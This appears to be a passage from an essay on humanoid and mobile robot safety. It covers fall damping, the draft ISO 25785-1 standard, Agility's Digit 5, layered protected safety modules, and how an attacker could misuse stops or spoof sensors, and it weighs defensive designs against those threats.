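Sometimes a robot cannot avoid falling, for example after a hard push. Synapticon tries to make the fall gentler by using its motor drives to actively damp the joints, so that the robot sinks instead of collapsing. Its safety controller also calculates how the body is moving and where the safety zones are, so that it can guide the fall. The controller has two 800-megahertz processor cores and handles up to 30 joints. Synapticon gives no test results.

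Damping is attractive as a last resort because a drive needs only its own joint's speed to oppose the motion. It could do this even if the main computer had failed or was under an attacker's control. Choosing where the robot falls is harder because the module needs people's locations.

### ISO 25785-1 and Digit 5

No published safety standard covers industrial robots that have to balance. The British standards body BSI describes this gap in a proposal for a new standard. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial sites.

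ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is supposed to fill the gap. It applies to any robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether it has legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was a committee draft under review. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), from a supplier involved in the work, reports that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. According to Novanta, the group wants to define safe outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them.

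The standard will not cover humanoids in homes. ISO limits it to workplaces that the public cannot freely enter and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for household robots. A second edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft in the approval phase in June 2026.

In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid it designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. Digit 5 uses sensors and AI to detect people nearby and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. It also signals with lights and sounds when it is about to move. The article adds that legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

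Sitting down is a sensible safe state because a seated robot can lose power without falling far. Tests will have to show whether Digit 5 can always sit down in time. Agility does not plan to ship the robot until 2027 (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*).

### How the protected module grows

Each of these robots needs more protected hardware and software than the one before.

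| Robot | What the fallback has to do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary pendulum | Keep a rod upright | Two angle sensors and control of one motor |
| Rover | Slow down and stop | Lidar, and control of the wheels |
| Humanoid | Stop, crouch and soften a fall | Tilt, joint and foot sensors, control of every leg joint, and a way to detect people |

Detecting people adds the most hardware and software to a robot's safety system. NVIDIA announced that Agility is building NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer and Halos software into the system that its Digit robot uses to detect people. The computer has 14 main processor cores, 128 gigabytes of memory and a separate "safety island" with its own power, clocks and connections. The software builds on NVIDIA's work for self-driving cars, which produced more than seven million lines of safety-assessed code.

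Assessment by specialists is valuable but gives far weaker assurance than a proof like seL4's, which would be infeasible for software of this size.

A maker can limit the damage by dividing the protected module into layers. The innermost layer would enforce torque and speed limits and damp the joints, using a few hundred lines of code and the sensors in the drives. Balance control would sit in a second layer and person detection in a third, and neither could loosen the innermost layer's limits. If an attacker got into the person detector, the robot might walk into someone, but only at the speed and force the innermost layer allowed.

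Some commercial designs, however, let an external system mute a machine's onboard safety functions. NVIDIA offers one in which cameras around a workplace track people and vehicles and send safety signals to the machines. In NVIDIA's example, an automated forklift keeps stopping inside a trailer because its own sensors wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles. When the cameras show that nobody is in the loading area, the system mutes the forklift's safety functions, and it restores them when someone steps in.

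Without the muting, the forklift could only crawl. NVIDIA's decision program runs on the safety island, and the system discards late messages and restores the onboard functions if a camera's view deteriorates. But the safety island protects the decision program without ensuring that the camera data are accurate. An attacker who could make an occupied loading area appear empty would switch off the forklift's protection, much as the false half-metre did in the braking example. The cameras, their network and the recognition software are therefore part of the trusted computing base.

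A household robot should not have this feature. Outside cameras could still tell it to slow down.

### Stops as a weapon

An attacker who controls the general-purpose software can always make the protected module stop the robot, even if the module works perfectly. The attacker can do this by requesting a forbidden speed, reporting an obstacle that isn't there or letting the heartbeat signal lapse.

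Safety engineers usually treat an unnecessary stop as a nuisance, but it compromises safety if it makes a humanoid fall. Nesti and colleagues write that a false lidar reading close to their rover would cause a stop that degrades performance without compromising safety. That is true for the rover because it stands still on a flat floor.

Accidental faults happen at random moments, but an attacker can wait for the most dangerous one. If a robot spends 1 per cent of its time on stairs, only about one random fault in a hundred will stop it there. An attacker with access to its cameras can stop it there every time, or when it is leaning over a child or carrying a pan of hot oil. Stopping is therefore a safe response only if it is safe whenever an attacker might trigger it.

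A stop that is harmless for one robot can do damage when many robots stop at once. If 500 stopped and each needed a minute of an operator's attention, one person would take more than eight hours to restart them. Robots stopped in corridors could also block people trying to leave a building.

Koetsier reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on a handheld pendant that can stop a Digit at once, and on systems that warn the robot about people its own sensors miss. If Digit stopped whenever it lost the pendant's radio signal, anyone with a jammer could stop it, but if it carried on, a jammer could disable the emergency stop. Losing the emergency stop is worse, so Digit should stop when it loses the signal, but in a way that keeps it balanced.

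The best defence is to make the module's reaction milder than a full stop wherever possible. When the general-purpose side commands too high a speed, the module can cap it and let the robot keep moving, as the rover's outer zones did. If messages stop arriving, the trusted controller can bring the robot to a standstill and keep it balanced. The controller should lower the robot into a crouch before cutting the power, and go straight to damping only if the motors, sensors or the module itself have failed. The module should choose between these responses using its own sensors, because otherwise an attacker could pick the most dangerous one.

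Repeated switching needs a limit too. An attacker could repeatedly trigger the monitor to take over and hand back control, and a walking robot might stumble at each change. The monitor could wait longer after each intervention before returning control to the untrusted software and, after the third or fourth, keep control until a person has checked the robot.

None of this guarantees that the robot will finish its job, since an attacker who controls the planner can stop sending instructions. That hardly matters for a robot carrying laundry, but a robot helping someone out of a bath cannot stand there holding them, so its trusted controller would also need to be able to lower the person gently onto a seat.
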